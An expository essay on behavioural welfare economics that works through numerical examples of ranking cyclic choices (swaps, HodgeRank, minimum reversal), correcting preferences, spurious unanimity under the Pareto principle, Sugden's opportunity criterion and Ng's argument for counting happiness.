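Counting swaps measures a mistake by the number of better options a person passed over, so passing over a slightly better option counts as much as passing over a far better one. An older index by Houtman and Maks instead counts how many choices the planner must discard to make the rest consistent, so even picking the worst of ten options counts as only one mistake. Both methods rank the boxes in the same order.

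The swaps method can also overrule a choice that Bernheim and Rangel's rule respects. Suppose the woman had taken A over B 49 times, B over C 49 times, C over A once, and B from all three once. The ordering A, B, C needs two swaps in 100 choices, and every other ordering needs at least 49. But Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks C above A, because she never took A when C was available. The swaps method ranks A above C because of 98 choices that compare them only indirectly, through B. Those choices are strong evidence for that ranking if she has a true ordering and sometimes slips, but much weaker evidence if she compares each pair of boxes by a different colour.

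### Using the strength of preferences

Suppose we also know how strong her preferences are. She would pay $3 to exchange B for A, $2 to exchange C for B and $1 to exchange A for C. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced a method called HodgeRank for data of this kind. It gives each option a score s, and chooses the scores so that the differences between them match the strengths as closely as possible. For the boxes, it minimises

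(s_A − s_B − 3)² + (s_B − s_C − 2)² + (s_C − s_A − 1)².

1. The strengths around the cycle add up to 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. The differences between any three scores add up to 0, so the method must remove 6 in total.
2. The sum of squares is smallest if it removes the same amount from each comparison, so it subtracts 2 from each.
3. A is then ahead of B by 1, B and C are level, and C's lead over A becomes −1. A therefore ranks one point above B and C, which tie.

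If every pair is compared equally often, these scores give the same ranking as adding up each option's net wins, weighted by strength, so HodgeRank extends the Borda count. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) explains that we can leave out of the sum any pairs the person has not compared. We only need to solve a set of linear equations to find the scores, which are unique up to a constant if the comparisons connect all the options.

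HodgeRank also measures how much of the data the scores fail to explain. The squares of the original strengths sum to 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The cyclic part accounts for 3·2² = 12 of this, and the scores for only 2. Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" and say that when it is large, there may be no reasonable overall ranking. By that standard, a planner should put little trust in these scores.

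In larger data sets, the cyclic part can show where a ranking is unreliable. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets whose preferences form cycles among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and also among caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. We could then trust the ranking of the two groups without trusting the order within either.

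A minimum-reversal method instead selects the ordering that reverses the smallest total strength of preference. The ordering A, B, C reverses only the preference for C over A, which has a strength of 1. C, A, B reverses a strength of 2, and each of the other orderings reverses at least 3. The method therefore selects A, B, C, which ranks B above C, as the woman prefers. When cycles overlap, reversing the weakest preference in each may not give the smallest total, because reversing one stronger preference may break several cycles. Checking every ordering is easy for three options, but ten options have 3,628,800 orderings. Jiang and colleagues point out that finding the best ordering is computationally intractable in general.

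HodgeRank can reverse a fairly strong preference to reduce the squared error in other comparisons. If the woman would pay $4 instead of $3 to exchange B for A, HodgeRank would subtract 7/3 from each comparison and place C above B by 1/3, although she would still pay $2 to exchange C for B. The minimum-reversal method would still rank the options A, B, C.

The choice to square the errors matters because it favours several small corrections over one large one. If we minimised the total size of the corrections instead, we could divide the 6 among the three comparisons in any way. Taking all of it from the preference for A over B would produce the ordering B, C, A. A planner who reverses the weakest preference assumes that it is either the most likely to be wrong or the least important to satisfy.

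The woman's cycle may not contain an error. Jiang and colleagues accept that someone's judgements can be genuinely cyclic, for example when she uses several criteria. *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and colleagues, 2020) shows that some cyclic choices fit a model in which a person combines several utility functions, each relevant to only some comparisons. A concern for red, green and blue balls would fit this description. If the model fits her, the cyclic part that HodgeRank removes reflects something she cares about.

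The strengths may also be hard to measure. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies HodgeRank to language models and measures strength by the share of comparisons that one option wins minus the share it loses. This would be a poor measure of how much someone cares. She might always take $2 over $1 but choose one surgeon over another only 60% of the time, even though the choice of surgeon matters far more to her.

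### How often each choice occurs

Suppose the woman chooses between A and C three times instead of once, and takes C each time. The swaps method counts that choice three times, HodgeRank gives the comparison three times the weight, and we can also count the choice three times in the minimum-reversal method.

| Method | Each choice once | C over A three times |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | A above B, B above C | A above B, B above C |
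| Transitive core | No ranking | No ranking |
| Swaps | A, B, C | C, A, B |
| HodgeRank | A, then B and C tied | C, A, B |
| Minimum reversal | A, B, C | C, A, B |

If she sometimes chooses by mistake, repeating her choice is evidence that she meant it, and a method should take this into account. But she may face that choice more often only because the shop keeps running out of B. Under the three methods that select an ordering, the shop's supply problems would then determine which box counts as best for her. The planner could avoid this by giving each set of options equal weight, but would then lose some of the evidence that repetition provides.

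### Excluding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel's rule and the transitive core may leave too much unranked to be useful. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, choices in new circumstances can remove comparisons but cannot add any. If someone takes x over y a thousand times and y over x once, the rule leaves x and y unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that choices might become almost useless as a guide if we included every conceivable circumstance.

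In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim replies that useful theories of behaviour generally imply a good deal of coherence, so the rule can still support a rich analysis. This is convincing when framing has small effects. If the student valued the mug at $3.12 as a chooser and $3.30 as a seller, the rule would leave only a narrow range of prices unresolved. When the two values are $3.12 and $7.12, the rule doesn't settle whether a planner should spend $5 on a mug for her.

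Bernheim and Rangel also allow the planner to exclude suspect choices before applying the rule, such as those made when someone was confused or manipulated. Suppose the planner excludes the woman's choice of C over A because she was in a hurry. The remaining choices give the complete ranking A, B, C. If the planner instead excludes her choice from all three boxes because seeing them together confused her, the rule produces the original cycle. The rule is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if at least one choice remains from every set. To restore that guarantee, the planner would have to offer her the three boxes again under better conditions.

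The planner cannot work out from the choices alone which ones to exclude. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who chooses y over x a day ahead, but x over y when the time comes. Some people would exclude the later choice, because temptation may have caused it. Others would exclude the earlier one, because a person may appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of her. To decide, the planner needs either a model of error or a view about which of the person's attitudes should count. *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2025) examines how values matter in such inferences.

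If box C had the wrong label when the woman took it, the planner can exclude that choice without deciding which box is better for her. But excluding it only because it conflicts with her other choices would be arbitrary.

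## Summing corrected preferences, or counting something else

The method a planner uses to correct people's preferences can decide which policy ranks highest. Suppose a hospital could restore ten patients with the condition from the standard gamble to full health for one year, or fund a rival programme that adds 2 healthy years for other people. The cure adds 1 healthy year if the condition is valued at 0.90 and 3.5 if that value is corrected to 0.65, the same gains as curing one patient for ten years. The correction therefore moves the cure ahead of the rival programme.

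The two programmes tie if the condition is worth 0.80, its value after correcting only for loss aversion. Random errors would mostly cancel in a larger group, but the full correction moves everyone's figure in the same direction. With a thousand patients, the cure would add 100 healthy years using one figure and 350 using the other.

The correction can also lower the value of a programme. It makes an extra year of life with the condition count for less, so it favours curing people over helping them live longer with the condition.

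### Whose agreement counts

Suppose a clinic can equip itself for an operation or for long-term care, but not for both. Its only patients, Grace and Hugo, both have the condition. The operation offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death. Both say they would need at least a 90% chance of full health to choose the operation, so both prefer care. The planner finds that Grace has the usual loss aversion and probability weights, while Hugo has neither. Correcting for these lowers Grace's figure to 0.65 and leaves Hugo's at 0.90. By the corrected figures, the operation is better than care by 0.15 for Grace and worse by 0.10 for Hugo. The total favours the operation by 0.05, although both patients reject it.

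The Pareto principle rules out the operation if it applies to Grace and Hugo's actual preferences, but it neither requires nor forbids the operation if it applies to their corrected preferences, because those disagree. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) distinguishes the Pareto principle from the claim that society should choose whatever gives everyone more welfare. A planner who thinks that corrected preferences measure welfare can therefore accept the claim about welfare and still overrule Grace and Hugo.

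Grace could object that this is paternalism, since the planner is overruling her about a risk to her own life. Hugo could object that, although nobody thinks he is mistaken, he must face a risk he rejects for the sake of a benefit that Grace doesn't want. His complaint seems at least as serious as hers, and calling the policy paternalistic does not capture it.

Some corrections are easier to defend than others. In *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, Thoma (2020) discusses "means paternalism", which overrules people only about how to achieve their own ends. She thinks it may be less problematic than other kinds, but asks why we should defer to people's mistakes about what is good for them but not to their mistakes about means. If the mistake is factual, a planner can often avoid the question by telling people the fact and letting them choose again.

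It isn't always clear whether a mistake is factual. An investment of $100 at 6% a year pays about $321 after 20 years. Someone who does not understand compound interest may value the investment less when she hears the rate than when she hears the final sum. Bernheim and two colleagues treat the valuation she makes from the final sum as correct. The economist Robert Sugden, in *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, objects that the rate and the final sum are equally good descriptions of the same payments. He calls it "rationalistic elitism" to infer that people make mistakes in everyday decisions because they don't know the mathematics.

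Sugden doubts that such a person has any definite belief about the final sum. But we could ask her, and if she expected $220, she would have made a factual error. Grace already knows the odds, so no similar question would reveal an error in her answer. The charge of paternalism is therefore much stronger in Grace's case.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Agreement can also be misleading when nobody has reasoned badly. Mongin imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Suppose Ilse expects heavy traffic in people and goods that would end the old way of life, and she would welcome that change. Jonas loves the old way of life but expects only light traffic and a little more convenience. Compared with having no bridge, heavy traffic is worth 4 to Ilse and −4 to Jonas, while light traffic is worth 0 to Ilse and 1 to Jonas.

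Ilse thinks a flood is 90% likely, so the bridge is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 to her. Jonas thinks it is 10% likely, so the bridge is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 to him. Both want the bridge, but Jonas would oppose it if they agreed that a flood was more than 20% likely.

Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. He argues that a social observer needs reasons for ranking one option above another, and that people's preferences are not reasons by themselves. The observer must therefore rely on the reasons behind the preferences, and here those reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the agreement between Ilse and Jonas does not show that it is.

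A preference utilitarian would say that preferences provide reasons by themselves. She should still be wary of this agreement, because Ilse's and Jonas's expected gains add up to 4.1, but the bridge will produce a total gain of 0 if the flood comes and 1 if it doesn't.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor better off. One group wants only the first result and the other wants only the second, but both support the bridge because each thinks the result it wants outweighs the one it dislikes. Mongin says their agreement is spurious too. This seems to go too far, because it would also discredit any compromise in which each side accepts something it dislikes to get something it wants. Both groups know what they are getting and gain on balance by their own standards.

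In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) respond to conflicting beliefs by restricting the Pareto principle. Their example is a duel between two gentlemen. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, so he will fight if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both are that confident, both prefer to fight, but their total utility will be −4 whoever wins.

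Gilboa and colleagues use "lottery" for an option whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Their restricted Pareto condition requires society to be indifferent between two lotteries if everyone is. The duel is not a lottery in this sense, so the condition doesn't apply to it. They assume that each person and society maximise subjective expected utility. They then prove that the condition holds exactly when

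- society's utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions (plus a constant), and
- society's probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities, with weights that add up to 1.

The condition constrains society's beliefs because people can agree about bets. If everyone thinks a coin is fair, everyone is indifferent between a bet that gives x on heads and y on tails and one that swaps the prizes. Society must then be indifferent too, so if it prefers x to y, it must also think the coin is fair. The rest of the proof extends this to events about which people disagree.

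The theorem allows zero and negative weights, so giving everyone some influence requires further conditions. With equal weights, society assigns each gentleman a 50% chance of winning and ranks the duel below not fighting.

However, Mongin gives an example in which averaging beliefs gives a badly wrong answer. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that they drew an even number of white balls between them. Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10%, because the other person would need to have drawn one too. Someone who didn't will answer 90%. If both answer 10%, the observer can infer that both balls were white and so the number is certainly even, but any weighted average of their answers is 10%.

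The two people would correct their answers if they heard each other's, so the problem arises only when they have not shared what they know. In a large society people usually have not, and the restricted condition would prevent a planner who knew more than any citizen from using her knowledge.

A planner could instead correct everyone's beliefs first, as Harsanyi proposed for Ron's medicine. If everyone then assigns the same probabilities, every option is a lottery in Gilboa and colleagues' sense, and agreement can no longer depend on conflicting beliefs. But society then uses the planner's probabilities, even if most people disagree with them.

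### Choosing a common unit

The planner could add up the ten patients' gains only because she put them on one scale, with 0 for death and 1 for full health. This scale assumes that a healthy year is worth the same to everyone, and correcting for loss aversion cannot establish that. Harsanyi's theorem does not settle how to compare the value of a healthy year between people, even when everyone's preferences are coherent.

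Suppose Grace and Hugo now have fully corrected preferences over three plans, A, B and C. One way to compare their preferences is to score each person's worst plan 0 and best plan 10. Another is to give each person 10 points to divide among the plans in proportion to how far each plan is above that person's worst.

| Rule | Person | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 0, best 10 | Grace | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
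| | Hugo | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| | Total | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Ten points to divide | Grace | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| | Hugo | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| | Total | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The first rule selects C and the second selects A. Both rules fit Grace's and Hugo's preferences perfectly and treat the two of them alike. The first gives each person the same distance between their best and worst plans. The second stops Hugo from getting more total points just for liking two plans, but it also makes his influence depend on how many similar plans are listed.

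Correcting one preference can also change how much a person's other preferences count. Suppose Grace's utilities are 1 for A, 0 for B and −9 for C, which she wrongly believes is dangerous. On the scale from 0 to 10, A is 1 point ahead of B. If she learns that C would be as good for her as B, A's lead grows to 10 points. Correcting her belief about C can therefore change society's choice between A and B, even though she has learned nothing new about either.

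Harsanyi's impartial observer could supply a unit for comparing different people's preferences by imagining life as each person. But *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* points out that an observer may be unable to acquire some of another person's traits without becoming someone else.

### Counting opportunities

Sugden (2004), in *The opportunity criterion*, avoids correcting preferences by valuing people's opportunities instead. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, applies this idea to an economy in which people exchange goods for money. Each person has an opportunity set, which contains the trades she may choose from (including no trade), and a regime specifies one such set for each person. A trade is dominated if her set contains another that leaves her with more money and the same amount of everything else. A regime satisfies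 the Opportunity Criterion if it meets two conditions:

- The trades people choose balance, so that the total bought of each good equals the total sold.
- For any balanced combination of trades that the regime does not allow, at least one person's trade in it is dominated.

Suppose Lena has coffee, Omar has money, and both may trade at $5 a kilo. The regime does not allow a sale at $6, but Omar's side of that sale is dominated, because he could buy the same amount for $5. Lena's side of a sale at $4 is also dominated, because she could sell the same amount for $5. The regime therefore satisfies the criterion if Lena wants to sell as much as Omar wants to buy. A ban on trade would violate it, because a sale at $5 would balance and neither side would be dominated.

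Lena doesn't need a consistent view of what her coffee is worth. She might sell more when she is in a good mood, or have cyclic preferences over different amounts of coffee and money. Sugden also defines a stronger criterion, which applies the same test to every group of people, allowing each group to use only what its members own. He proves that every regime with a single market price for each good satisfies this criterion if the total amount people choose to buy of each good equals the total they choose to sell. As the economy grows by adding copies of everyone in it, only such regimes continue to satisfy the criterion.

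Sugden still assumes that everyone values extra money, and that people's behaviour is predictable enough for someone to set prices at which their trades balance. These assumptions are much weaker than the vNM axioms, but much less follows from them. The criterion does not cover distribution, so free trade could satisfy it even if Lena owned almost everything. It also doesn't determine whether the hospital should cure the ten patients or fund the rival programme.

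Sugden would reply that he is addressing citizens considering which institutions would serve their own interests, not a planner who weighs some people's gains against others' losses. A 30-year-old can want a larger pension without knowing whether she will spend it on a cruise or on care. This uncertainty is a good reason to value opportunity, though someone who expects to give in to temptation might reasonably want fewer options.

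Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's criticism of preference purification but denies that it justifies giving up on ranking options. She bases people's interests on their desires for particular features of the options, such as taste, health and cost. People combine these desires into a preference only when they have to choose. If someone picks cake in one setting and fruit in another, both choices may be permissible ways of combining her desires, so it may be indeterminate which is better for her. If she always picks fruit, this is evidence that fruit serves her desires better. Thoma therefore defends Bernheim and Rangel's rule.

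Sugden answers that what matters to a person may depend on context as much as her choices do. If he is right, Thoma's approach may leave very little ranked. But if people's desires are stable and only their relative weights are unclear, a planner could assign each person a set of utility functions, one for each permissible weighting, and add these sets as she did for Carol and David. She would still need a common unit, and each function would still have to satisfy the vNM axioms.

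### Counting happiness

Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, argues that Harsanyi's own reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him to happiness. Harsanyi ignores a compulsive wish to keep washing one's hands. Ng thinks the compulsion should be cured because the person would be happier without it. He concludes that informed preferences matter only because satisfying them usually makes people happier. For example, a woman may know that a box contains a deeply distressing photograph and still be too curious to resist looking. Ng thinks a colleague who took the box away would be doing her a favour.

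Ng also argues that adding up preferences can count some people's welfare more than once. In his example, person 1 cares only about his own welfare, while person 2's utility equals her own welfare plus half of person 1's.

| Option | Welfare of 1 and 2 | Total welfare | Utility of 1 and 2 | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 2, 7 | 9 | 2, 8 | 10 |
| y | 6, 2 | 8 | 6, 5 | 11 |

Option x has more total welfare, but y has more total utility, because person 1's welfare counts fully in his own utility and at half weight in hers. Ng would still count the grief of a mother who loses her child, because grief lowers her own welfare. He would exclude only the part of her concern that does not affect how she feels.

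A preference utilitarian could accept this point, exclude preferences about other people's lives, and still count informed preferences about one's own. She could also resist Ng's broader argument. Correcting Ron's error about the medicine served his own aim, but a scientist who wants to make a discovery, and knows that it will make her less happy, has made no such error. Harsanyi accepted that people have desires that do not aim at happiness, like this one. To dismiss the scientist's desire, Ng must also claim that only happiness is good in itself. He defends this by appealing to our direct experience of pleasure and pain, but the scientist could accept that pleasure is good and still think that knowledge is too.

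If we count happiness instead of preferences, it no longer matters whether the preferences of the woman with the ornament boxes are consistent. We can ask how happy each of the three boxes would make her, and those amounts cannot form a cycle. This works only if her enjoyment of a box does not depend on which alternative she turned down.

The results may differ from those of any correction to her preferences. Suppose the ten patients have adapted to their condition and are 95% as happy as they would be in full health. The cure then adds the equivalent of only 0.5 healthy years, so the rival programme ranks higher again.

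Ng concedes that vNM utilities alone don't allow comparisons between people. To make them, he uses the smallest increase in pleasure a person can notice as his unit, and counts it equally for everyone. Even this unit requires some consistency beneath what people notice. The tea drinker who cannot taste a small difference in sugar can taste several such differences added together. Ng therefore assumes that she has finer underlying preferences, which she would express if her senses were perfect.

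To compare risky policies, a planner also needs a rule for uncertain happiness. Ng favours maximising expected happiness. He argues that risk aversion about money makes sense because each extra dollar adds less happiness, but that happiness, as our ultimate aim, cannot have diminishing value in the same way. Buchak could accept this and still give extra weight to the worst possible outcomes, so Ng has to defend independence even though he no longer counts preferences.
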